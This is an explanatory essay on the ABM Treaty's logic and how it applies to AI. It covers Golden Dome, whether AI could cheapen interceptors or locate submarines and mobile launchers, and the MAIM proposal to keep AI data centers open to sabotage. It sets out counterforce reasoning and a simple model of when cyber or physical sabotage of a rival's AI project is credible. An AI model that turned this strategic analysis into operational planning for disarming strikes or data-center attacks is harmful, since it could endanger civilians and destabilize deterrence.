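# The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty argument against strategic defenses, and its application to AI

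## How a missile shield can make both sides less safe

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. An ABM system uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. During the 1960s, US officials came to think that such a shield, though purely defensive, could leave both countries less safe. Its owner might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles in response. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, which is why Washington can now plan a nationwide shield, Golden Dome. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the same argument to missile defenses that AI might improve, to the protection of AI data centers from sabotage, and to AI in cyber defense. The argument's premises are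 easiest to see in the original case, where officials put numbers on them.

### Assured destruction

The argument starts from assured destruction, which kept each superpower from attacking the other. The term was used by Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) defines it as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Deterrence therefore depends on the retaliatory force, the weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to respond, rather than on the size of the whole arsenal. A country with thousands of weapons has no assured destruction if an enemy can destroy them all before they are launched.

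In 1967 the United States had, by McNamara's count, 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

When both sides have assured destruction, they are mutually vulnerable, because each can do unacceptable damage to the other no matter what the other does first. Each side can only guess how much damage the other's leaders would find unacceptable. According to *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a critical review for the Pentagon, McNamara guessed in January 1968 that killing a fifth to a fourth of the Soviet population would be enough.

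### A shield behind a first strike

Suppose one side has N warheads and its rival strikes first. A share s of the warheads survives. The survivors are fired back, and the rival's shield stops I of them. The number that land is

sN − I

or zero, if I is larger than sN.

A hypothetical example shows why this worried people. A shield that can stop 100 warheads barely matters against an attack by 1,000, since 900 get through. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the other side's 1,000 warheads, only 100 remain to retaliate, and the shield can stop them all. A defense far too weak to protect a country from an all-out attack can therefore still block retaliation after a first strike, so to the other side it looks like part of a plan to attack.

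In a crisis, the side with the shield may then believe it can strike first and survive the retaliation. The other side, fearing a first strike, has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Strategists call the absence of these pressures first-strike stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first.

By the same formula, a shield is harmless when s is high. If half of the 1,000 warheads survive, 400 still land, so the shield has changed little. Submarines at sea keep s high. A shield becomes dangerous when its owner also has offensive weapons accurate enough to lower s, and American planners feared that the Soviet Union would have both. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of December 1966, McNamara described the most severe threat as an extensive Soviet ABM system combined with accurate missiles carrying several warheads each.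 The missiles would destroy Minutemen in their silos, and the interceptors would stop a large part of what was left.

(Real retaliation is messier than a subtraction. Interceptors miss and decoys draw them off, while a country that has just absorbed a nuclear attack may struggle to coordinate its reply.)

### McNamara's figures

McNamara wrote the memo when the decision on whether to deploy Nike-X, the American ABM system, had become hard to put off. The Soviets were building an ABM system around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X, and Congress had voted money to prepare for its production. McNamara compared two versions, both of which covered the whole continental United States with long-range interceptors. The light version added a thin layer of short-range interceptors around 25 cities, at an investment cost of $9.9 billion. The heavy version put a denser layer around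 50 cities, for $19.4 billion. He then projected American deaths in an all-out war in 1976, with and without a Soviet response to the deployment.

| US deaths (millions) | Soviets strike first, no Soviet buildup | Soviets strike first, after buildup | US strikes first, no Soviet buildup | US strikes first, after buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| Light shield | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
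| Heavy shield | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

The shield greatly reduces American deaths only if the Soviets don't respond, which McNamara thought "a most unrealistic assumption". In the columns for an American first strike, Soviet retaliation kills 80 million Americans with no shield but 5 million with the heavy one. A Soviet planner who wants assured destruction therefore has a reason to build more missiles. McNamara assumed the Soviets would restore the old figure, and modeled a response of 200 additional mobile missiles against the light shield or 650 against the heavy one, which removes most of the shield's benefit. The shield thus undermines arms-race stability, the condition in which neither side's building pushes the other to build more.

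The full Soviet response cancels most of the heavy shield's benefit, but the shield still saves 25 million American lives in a Soviet first strike. McNamara wrote that the shield would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", which is a judgment about what 75 million deaths mean to a country that can't be calculated from the death tolls. He concluded that both sides would spend a great deal more "without any gain in real security". The claim that shields make war more likely is stronger, and it also depends on the first-strike argument.

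In the table, the heavy shield reduces the benefit of striking first if there is no Soviet buildup. Without a shield, the United States loses 100 million people if it waits and 80 million if it strikes first, so striking first saves 20 million. With the shield, striking first saves only 5 million. But the shield also lowers the death toll, and a government in a desperate crisis might risk 5 million deaths when it would never risk 80 million. An argument against shields that uses these figures has to rest on that lower death toll.

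McNamara heavily qualified these numbers. Past experience suggested to him that the cost estimates were 50 to 100 percent too low, and he expected a shield against the Soviet Union to end up costing about $40 billion over ten years. The death tolls include only deaths from blast and fallout, not from fire, disease or social collapse, and they assume that the interceptors work well.

The usual measure of whether the Soviets could afford to respond is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. McNamara's estimates of the ratio vary with how many Americans Soviet leaders believed they had to be able to kill in a second strike to deter Washington.

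| US deaths thought enough to deter (millions) | Soviet spending needed to offset $1 of US spending |
|---|---|
| 22 | $0.25 |
| 33 | $0.50 |
| 44 | $1.00 |
| 55 | $1.25 |
| 66 | $1.67 |

Offense costs much less than defense at the top of the table, but the defender has the advantage at the bottom. McNamara's yardstick for the Soviet Union was the death of a fifth to a fourth of the population. For the United States, which had roughly 215 million people in the mid-1970s, that comes to about 43 to 54 million deaths. Around that level, the two sides pay about the same. The Soviet response he modeled aimed for 70 to 75 million deaths, which is beyond the table's last row. The memo therefore shows that the Soviets had the means to cancel a shield, but not that doing so was cheap. The forecast that they would pay rests on McNamara's belief that they were determined to keep their deterrent.

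One good reason for McNamara's belief was that his own department was behaving the same way. To hedge against a full Soviet shield and Soviet multiple-warhead missiles, Congress had already funded the Minuteman III, a missile with three independently aimed warheads, and a faster schedule for the Poseidon submarine missile. Over five or six years, the Pentagon had also spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other devices for penetrating defenses. McNamara told Johnson that a better Soviet defense would require more American offense, which "is precisely what we are now doing".

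The Soviet defense was mostly hypothetical. The Soviets were heading for 96 launchers around Moscow, and intelligence analysts could not agree whether a second system, which the Americans called Tallinn, was meant for missiles or only for bombers. McNamara planned for the worse case, in which the major Soviet cities would have defenses by the early 1970s. The State Department's Office of the Historian notes in its summary of the records that Tallinn turned out to be weak and no major threat to American retaliation. New offensive weapons take years to develop, so planners who wait for proof of a shield may be too late to counter it. If they start earlier, they will sometimes be responding to a shield that is never built.

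### Silos and cities

This argument does not apply to every interceptor. An interceptor that guards a missile silo raises s, the share of the defender's own force that survives an attack, so the rival has less to gain from striking first. The rival also keeps its deterrent, because the defender's cities are as exposed as before. An interceptor that guards a city raises I, the number of the rival's retaliating warheads that never land. Some believers in assured destruction therefore supported silo defenses and opposed city defenses.

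Defending missile silos could let many more missiles survive an attack. In the worst case McNamara considered, only 90 Minutemen would survive a Soviet strike in 1974. A limited Nike-X deployment, costing about $4 billion and including interceptors for the missile fields, would raise the number to 280.

In practice, defending silos is hard to separate from defending cities. The same $4 billion deployment included long-range interceptors covering much of the country, and McNamara calculated that it would also cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 85 million if the Soviets did not react to the deployment. A rival observing the radars and interceptors cannot easily tell how much of a shield is meant for silos, or how quickly its owner could extend it to cities.

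### From the memo to the treaty

McNamara recommended talks with Moscow and a light deployment for other purposes, rather than a defense of cities against the Soviet Union. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, disliked the reasoning. In London in February 1967 he asked British ministers what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to the U.S. Department of State's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). But he also conceded that one side's defenses stimulate the other's offense, and he worried that money saved on shields would go into offensive missiles.

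In June McNamara put the case to him in person, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Read, in a *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, records that Kosygin complained of a "commercial approach" and said he would discuss offensive and defensive weapons only together. Johnson answered that the United States meant both. Kosygin had a point: if neither side has a shield and both keep adding missiles, neither is safer. (Both countries did go on adding warheads to their missiles after the treaty.)

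McNamara made the argument public in a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said the Soviets would respond to a heavy American shield by building enough offensive weapons to cancel it, a pattern he called the "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He then announced that the United States would nonetheless build a thin shield against China. Morton Halperin, who worked on the issue at the Pentagon, called the speech the most puzzling event in the affair, and in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972) he looked for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics. TIME reported at the time that Johnson had, as usual, taken a middle position.

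The thin shield also had a strategic logic. By the memo's estimates, an attack by 75 Chinese missiles would kill 10 million Americans without the shield and 1 million with it. When N is that small, a modest I is enough, even without a first strike. Washington was willing to accept mutual vulnerability with Moscow but not with Beijing. But McNamara warned that pressure would build to expand the thin system into a heavy one aimed at the Soviets, as quoted in *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial on the speech.

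Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) forbids a defense of the national territory and "a base for such a defense", meaning groundwork that a country could quickly expand into one. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each area. Article V bans systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Article VI forbids giving other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to intercept strategic ones, which addressed the kind of ambiguity that Tallinn had raised.

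In 1974 a *Protocol to the Treaty* cut the number of areas each side could defend from two to one. The Soviets kept their defense of Moscow. The Americans briefly defended missile silos in North Dakota and dismantled the system in 1976, according to PNND's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

One hundred interceptors were very few compared with the missile forces of the time. McNamara's memo projected that the United States would have 6,931 missile warheads in 1976. If a Soviet first strike destroyed nine-tenths of them, about 690 would remain. Even if each of the 100 interceptors around Moscow destroyed one warhead, about 590 would get through.

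Neither side had to rely on the other's word, because Article XII let each country verify compliance with its own monitoring equipment, mainly reconnaissance satellites, which the treaty calls "national technical means". Both sides promised not to interfere with this equipment or hide things from it. Satellites could verify compliance because the treaty limited things that can be counted from orbit, such as launchers and very large radars. A joint commission handled ambiguous cases, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its "supreme interests".

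### The critics

Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a policy research organization, thought the doctrine of assured destruction was perverse. He added "mutual" to the name to get the acronym MAD, which stuck, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* recounts. He argued that governments exist to protect their people, and that Americans had not created a Department of Defense in order to become hostages. He also thought it wrong to set up a permanent system that would kill millions of innocent civilians if it ever failed. In *For the ABM*, Brennan (1969) wanted massive defenses on both sides that would save lives, whereas the system then proposed would mainly protect missiles.

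*Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes McNamara's point that $10 to $20 billion of missile defense could cut American deaths in certain wars from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Those figures assume that the Soviet attack would stay the same strength. TIME reported McNamara's reply that the Soviets would build more warheads, bringing deaths back to 120 million. In his own earlier memo, however, he had estimated that after the Soviets responded, the shield would still save a quarter of the lives it would otherwise have saved.

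McGeorge Bundy, formerly national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, replied with a different argument. He wrote that no real political leader would accept even one hydrogen bomb on one city, so the prospect of retaliation deters leaders long before the death toll would reach the millions. This fairly explains why deterrence usually works, but it doesn't help anyone if deterrence fails through accident or miscalculation, which was Brennan's concern.

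His better answer was to limit offensive missiles tightly and let defenses grow, so that no missile buildup would overwhelm the shield. Heavy defenses would also make a few hidden missiles matter less, which would make inspection less of a problem. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser and an opponent of ABM, conceded that this might make missile defense "a good thing", but he did not believe that Congress, the military and the manufacturers would hold back on offense once defenses began to threaten deterrence. The two sides of the debate now agreed about how shields and missiles interact, but disagreed about whether a cap on missiles would hold, and nobody had tried one. The transition would also be awkward, because one country's shield would probably be ready before the other's.

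Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist long associated with the RAND Corporation, disputed the claim that Soviet weapons policy merely answered an American threat. In the introduction to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), the military historian Michael Howard credits him with demolishing that idea, and writes that Moscow had its own agenda. Some evidence supports Wohlstetter. Boylan and colleagues point out that when the United States greatly strengthened its air defenses in the 1950s, the Soviets did not respond with a significantly better or larger bomber force. McNamara noted in his memo that Moscow had spent heavily on air defense for more than a decade although about 85 percent of American bombers could get through, which does not look like a carefully calculated response to American forces.

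This seriously weakens the claim that every deployment automatically provokes a matching response. But the case against a heavy shield requires only that a rival act when its ability to retaliate is truly in danger. Air defenses left the Soviets an obvious alternative, which was to use missiles. The best-documented reaction to a shield in these years is the American one, which McNamara recorded in his own memo, and it is weaker evidence of how Moscow would have behaved.

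Some historians doubt that the argument had much to do with the treaty. They think Washington signed because it was losing a competition and wanted to halt it. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), briefing points from the month of the signing (SALT was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), fit this view. They say that the Soviets were in full production of both missiles and interceptors, that the United States could not race them in numbers of missiles until 1978, and that an ABM race might fail to win political support at home. These are strong reasons not to treat the treaty as proof that either government had accepted mutual vulnerability. But even officials who wanted an advantage had concluded that a shield was a poor way to get one. The same notes warn that the Soviets could offset an American shield by deploying more missiles and interceptors of their own.

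## Whether AI could make missile defense work, and what rivals would do

The American officials who negotiated the ABM Treaty thought a missile shield was not worth its cost, because the Soviets could offset it with more missiles. In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of those negotiators and by then an adviser to President Reagan, turned this objection into a test for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research program for a shield based partly in space. Nitze said the United States should deploy such a shield only if an enemy could not destroy it before attacking, and only if adding to it cost less than adding the missiles needed to beat it. The program ended in 1993 without deploying a shield.

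The second condition is the cost-exchange ratio again, this time comparing the cost of one more missile with the cost of one more interceptor. If AI helped a shield pass Nitze's test, a rival would gain nothing by building more missiles, and the arms-race objection would fall away. But the first-strike objection would grow stronger, because a shield that a rival can't afford to overwhelm is the kind that most threatens its retaliatory force.

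### After the treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty. He argued that the Soviet Union was gone and that the treaty kept Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and small hostile states. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan three years earlier. Bush's argument was much like the 1967 case for a thin shield against China, and it has held up fairly well. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego oppose a nationwide shield, but in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) they write that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each.

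The missile defense the United States built after leaving the treaty is small. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale counts 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the treaty allowed at a single site, and gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of a hit to about 96 percent, if the misses are independent, but then 44 interceptors cover only 11 warheads. Lamb and Grego estimate that a limited coercive strike by Russia or China would use about 60 warheads.

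Russia still reacted to the US withdrawal. In June 2002, the day after it took effect, Moscow declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had linked the two treaties in 2000, before Bush took office. Lamb and Grego note in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026) that Vladimir Putin announced new nuclear delivery systems in 2018 and presented them as a direct response to the withdrawal. One was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Its design is better evidence of Russian concern about interceptors than Putin's speech, because a country whose ordinary missiles already get through has little use for such a torpedo unless it worries about interceptors.

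But the speech came two weeks before a presidential election, and in 2001 Putin had called the withdrawal a mistake that did not threaten Russia's security. Russia's deployed arsenal also did not grow. Russia signed two more treaties with the United States, in 2002 and 2010, that lowered the number of deployed warheads. The withdrawal seems to have changed the kinds of weapons Russia built much more than the number.

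China had far fewer missiles, so a few dozen interceptors mattered more to it. It has since put several warheads on some of its missiles and tested maneuvering gliders, both sensible responses to missile defense. It is less clear why China built the hundreds of new silos that appeared in satellite images in 2021. They appeared 17 years after the United States deployed its first interceptors, and they would also help China survive a first strike or stand firmer in a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese officials complain about American missile defense, but their complaints don't establish how much of the buildup it caused.

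### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a shield against Russia and China as well as smaller states. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, as quoted by SpaceWar, aims to defeat "large missile barrages" at an acceptable cost.

The first stage is much narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September that it would prioritize defense against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", meaning a surprise strike on national leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage would link existing systems by 2028, and a second stage with lasers and other new technology would follow by 2035.

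Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The estimates differ partly because they price different systems. CBO priced one that would do what the executive order asks, because the Pentagon had published no design and refused CBO's requests for briefings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the number of interceptors in space. In November Senate appropriators asked for an independent estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

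Most of CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines burn, before it releases warheads and decoys. An interceptor has to be close by to reach the missile in time, but satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are too far away. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), CBO estimates that engaging ten missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. Each satellite lasts only five years, so nearly 1,600 would need replacing every year.

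That comes to 780 satellites, or about $17 billion, for each missile in the salvo. A rival can add an eleventh missile for a small fraction of that, so on these numbers the orbital layer fails Nitze's test badly. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome-style missile shield could cost up to $1.2T over 20 years* reports that CBO also warns that to "fully engage" an attack does not mean to defeat it, and that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the whole system. Guetlein replies that outsiders are scaling up the cost of old systems he isn't building. He has also told Congress that the Pentagon won't produce interceptors in space if they prove unaffordable. Flight tests begin in 2027.

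AI enters the program mainly through command and control, the software that gathers sensor data and assigns interceptors to targets. The first large tests, held this summer, focused on this software and the links from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in speeding up command-and-control decisions. Guetlein also lists AI among the technologies that might lower the cost of each kill.

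### Whether a shield that fails can still provoke

Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defense against Russia or China for the foreseeable future. They still think that trying to build one will make nuclear war more likely, because rivals plan against what the defense might become. A program with an official mandate, an extremely ambitious goal and a budget in the hundreds of billions gives Russian and Chinese planners reason to act early. The quickest step is to put more warheads on existing missiles, and Russia has been free to do that since February 2026, when the last treaty limits on its strategic forces expired.

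Golden Dome's defenders reject the idea that it must provide complete protection. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defense can protect the entire country all the time. A shield that stops a dozen missiles would still take away a rival's option of firing a few to frighten Washington into backing down, and it might save a city from an accidental launch. The Heritage Foundation (2026) presents Golden Dome simply as a way to protect Americans from missile attack. Supporters can add that China was digging silos well before anyone proposed the program.

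These are good reasons to want a limited shield, but they don't address Lamb and Grego's argument, which is about what planners in Moscow or Beijing infer from an executive order that names peer adversaries. McNamara's Pentagon reacted as they predict rivals would, funding new warheads to counter a Soviet shield that was mostly hypothetical. But the Soviets hardly reacted to American air defenses in the 1950s. CBO calls the strategic consequences "unclear" because they depend on how an adversary sees the shield and chooses to respond. A program that stopped at its 2028 stage would give rivals less to fear, but they can't be sure it will stop there.

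### Decoys and decision time

AI could improve a missile shield without adding interceptors, by helping it tell warheads from decoys. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in the vacuum of space, so an attacker can surround each warhead with cheap decoys. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, accepted that machine learning could compare data from many sensors to pick out the warheads, and could predict their paths faster. But it would have to learn from reliable data about Russian and Chinese decoys, which both countries have good reason to hide. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data.

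Pimpale describes a way to tell warheads from decoys by weight, without knowing what the decoys look like. A laser pulse burns a little material off the surface of each object, and the puff of vapor pushes a light decoy slightly off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead.

If each warhead is accompanied by nine decoys that the defense can't tell from it, learning to sort them perfectly is worth as much as a tenfold increase in interceptors. But even if 44 interceptors never missed and were never fooled, they could stop only 44 warheads, so the defender would have to buy more to stop a larger salvo.

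Faster decisions matter most in the boost phase, which lasts only a few minutes and leaves a person almost no time to confirm a launch. Lamb and Grego fear that interceptors built for this phase would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. An interceptor fired in error is far less dangerous than a nuclear missile fired in error, but a nervous rival might mistake a burst of interceptors for the start of an attack.

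### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Better sorting raises I, the number of retaliating warheads that the shield stops. AI that finds hidden weapons lowers s, the share that survives a first strike, and this could matter much more. With 1,000 warheads, lowering s from one-half to one-tenth removes 400 from the retaliation, about nine times as many as the existing American interceptors could stop even if none missed.

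Submarines are the hardest to find. AI might detect them by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up the wake of a submerged boat. Pimpale also suggests using satellites with lasers to scan the upper 200 meters of the sea in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine only occasionally, and that underwater drones would then have to follow it.

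Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Their owners can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. One boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses a single boat has failed. Trackers have had a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Even then, he says, the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

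Mobile launchers are easier to detect, since they are large trucks and there are plenty of parade photographs to train AI on. In peacetime Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons at known locations, which is why Pimpale thinks a surprise attack is the most feasible kind. Once the trucks disperse, Pimpale expects each side to respond to the other's countermeasures. Within weeks or months, the defender would build tunnels of wire mesh and cloth to hide the trucks from radar and cameras. The attacker might then use satellites that detect engine exhaust, and the defender would have to seal the tunnels or electrify the trucks, at much greater expense. The defender has the advantage at first, since it can build the mesh tunnels faster than the attacker can launch a constellation of satellites.

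In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues more generally that a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to all go right, and that nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. An AI's estimate of success would rest on simulations that no one could check, however good the AI was. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a system's report locating all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

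This is a strong argument against a planned attack in peacetime. It is weaker in a crisis, when a leader who expects war anyway may see poor odds in striking first but worse odds in waiting to be attacked. Fearon grants this and thinks mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely danger than a premeditated strike.

### The price of an interceptor

The boldest claim for AI is that it could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. (Real long-range missiles and interceptors cost far more, but the argument depends on the ratio.) He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. If interceptors cost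 $100,000 while missiles stayed at $1 million, it would make financial sense to build interceptors.

The example assumes a larger cost cut than the forecast does. The tenfold cut in the forecast would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which is only parity. The example's $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut.

His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and overhead such as finance and legal work makes up another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing what they sell. If AI did all the research and overhead for free, total cost would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production to become three to five times cheaper, and a hundredfold cut would require it to become 31 to 51 times cheaper.

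Some of that is plausible. Pimpale points out that a star tracker, the device a satellite uses to orient itself, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because the cost of design and testing is spread over few units. Production budgets also include engineers whose work AI might do. But free design wouldn't make metal, fuel and welding 50 times cheaper. In his own longer analysis, Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of an American ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, but its silo costs $21 million, mostly for labor and materials. Together they would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold, unless many interceptors share a launch site.

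Pimpale's argument from price alone is weaker than his argument that the shield has to stop only the missiles that survive a first strike. If one missile in ten would survive, a rival has to buy ten to add one to its retaliation. The table applies this to his prices to show how much the shield's owner must spend to offset each dollar the rival spends on new missiles, assuming that one interceptor always stops one missile.

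| Interceptor price | All missiles survive | Half survive | One in ten survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| $1 million | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.01 |

When only a tenth of a rival's missiles survive, the expensive interceptor already breaks even. Finding the rival's forces can therefore help missile defense as much as cutting its price tenfold.

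Assuming one interceptor per missile is generous to the defender, though. If each missile carries five warheads and each warhead takes four shots, every figure in the table rises twentyfold. Even with the $100,000 interceptor, the defender then spends two dollars for each dollar the rival spends on missiles, if all those missiles survive. AI could lower the defender's costs through better aim, or by packing many small interceptors onto one rocket, as Pimpale proposes. The rival can respond by buying submarines instead of silos so that more of its new missiles survive.

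His plan for space has the same weakness. He estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion, at $100,000 each to build and another $100,000 each to launch, and that stopping ten missiles fired together from one place could take all of them. Each additional missile in the salvo would require another 10,000 interceptors, at a cost of $2 billion. A superpower could afford the constellation, and it might stop a few stray missiles, but it would still fail Nitze's test against a rival that could launch more missiles at once.

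All of this assumes that the price of the rival's missiles doesn't change. If AI makes missiles and interceptors cheaper by the same factor, the defender still spends ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. If interceptors become ten times cheaper and missiles three times cheaper, the defender still spends about three dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on a long lead in AI as well as good AI. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and the time to build an effective shield at three to five years. A rival seven months behind would have the same savings long before the shield was ready. Russia has no comparable AI industry and is more vulnerable than China, but decoys and extra warheads don't require advanced AI.

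Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect mutual vulnerability to last because the other side has time to respond and many of its options are low-tech. Lalwani allows that a very sudden leap in AI could change this. Fearon goes further and argues that even a perfect missile shield would not end vulnerability, because a country can deliver nuclear weapons by underwater drone or smuggle them in ahead of time. The formula sN − I counts only warheads that arrive by missile. Pimpale answers that sonar and torpedoes could stop an underwater drone like Poseidon near the coast. That may be right, but they would not stop a smuggled bomb, and Bundy thought the prospect of one bomb in one city was enough to deter any real leader.

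### Fear of a shield that does not exist yet

The technical argument that countries will remain vulnerable is stronger, unless one country gains a lead of years. But new weapons take years to build, so governments have to act before they know which side is right. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon (Kreps and colleagues), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever it can do. Fear of a disarming strike may lead a government to act first even if such a strike is impossible.

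Pimpale expects such effects before anyone finishes a large system. Governments that doubt their deterrent will add weapons and allow less time for decisions. They may also rely more on launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. A first strike can't destroy missiles that have already launched, but under this policy a false alarm could start a war. Fearon doubts that AI will end mutual vulnerability, but agrees that the steps countries take to preserve it could themselves be dangerous.

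A treaty could limit interceptors or satellites, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign one while it expects to win. The lagging country could instead try to reduce the lead by cutting off its rival's supply of chips or sabotaging its training runs. He thinks this would work only before the rival had finished training the AI that mattered.

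## Whether states should leave AI data centers open to sabotage

A country that falls behind in AI can try to sabotage the leader's projects before the leader finishes them. That option is the basis for a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In the standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The threat works only while the projects stay vulnerable, so *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the ABM Treaty as a precedent for "formal understandings" against fortifying data centers.

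### Why a state might stay vulnerable

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that if only one state had it, that state could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even end nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or go wrong.

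MAIM is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months in today's AI does not pose that kind of threat, but during a recursion a small lead might quickly become too large to close.

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could act in time because advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are hard to bury because they are so large and hot. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival could begin with covert interference, escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, attack the buildings. If every government expects this, racing for sole control of superintelligence looks futile, and slowing down together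 under inspection looks better.

Hardening a facility makes attack or sabotage less likely to disable it, which would weaken the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They would take it as confirmation of a state's hostile intentions if it hardened its facilities anyway and refused inspections.

### Hardening as a deadline

Suppose a rival values stopping a project at V and would pay C for attacking it, mostly in the risk of retaliation. If the attack works with probability p, the threat to attack is credible while

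pV > C

In an example with invented numbers, V is 100 and C is 40. At p = 0.8, the attack is worth 80 on average, which is more than C, so the threat holds. If hardening lowers p to 0.3, the attack is worth only 30, less than C, and the threat fails.

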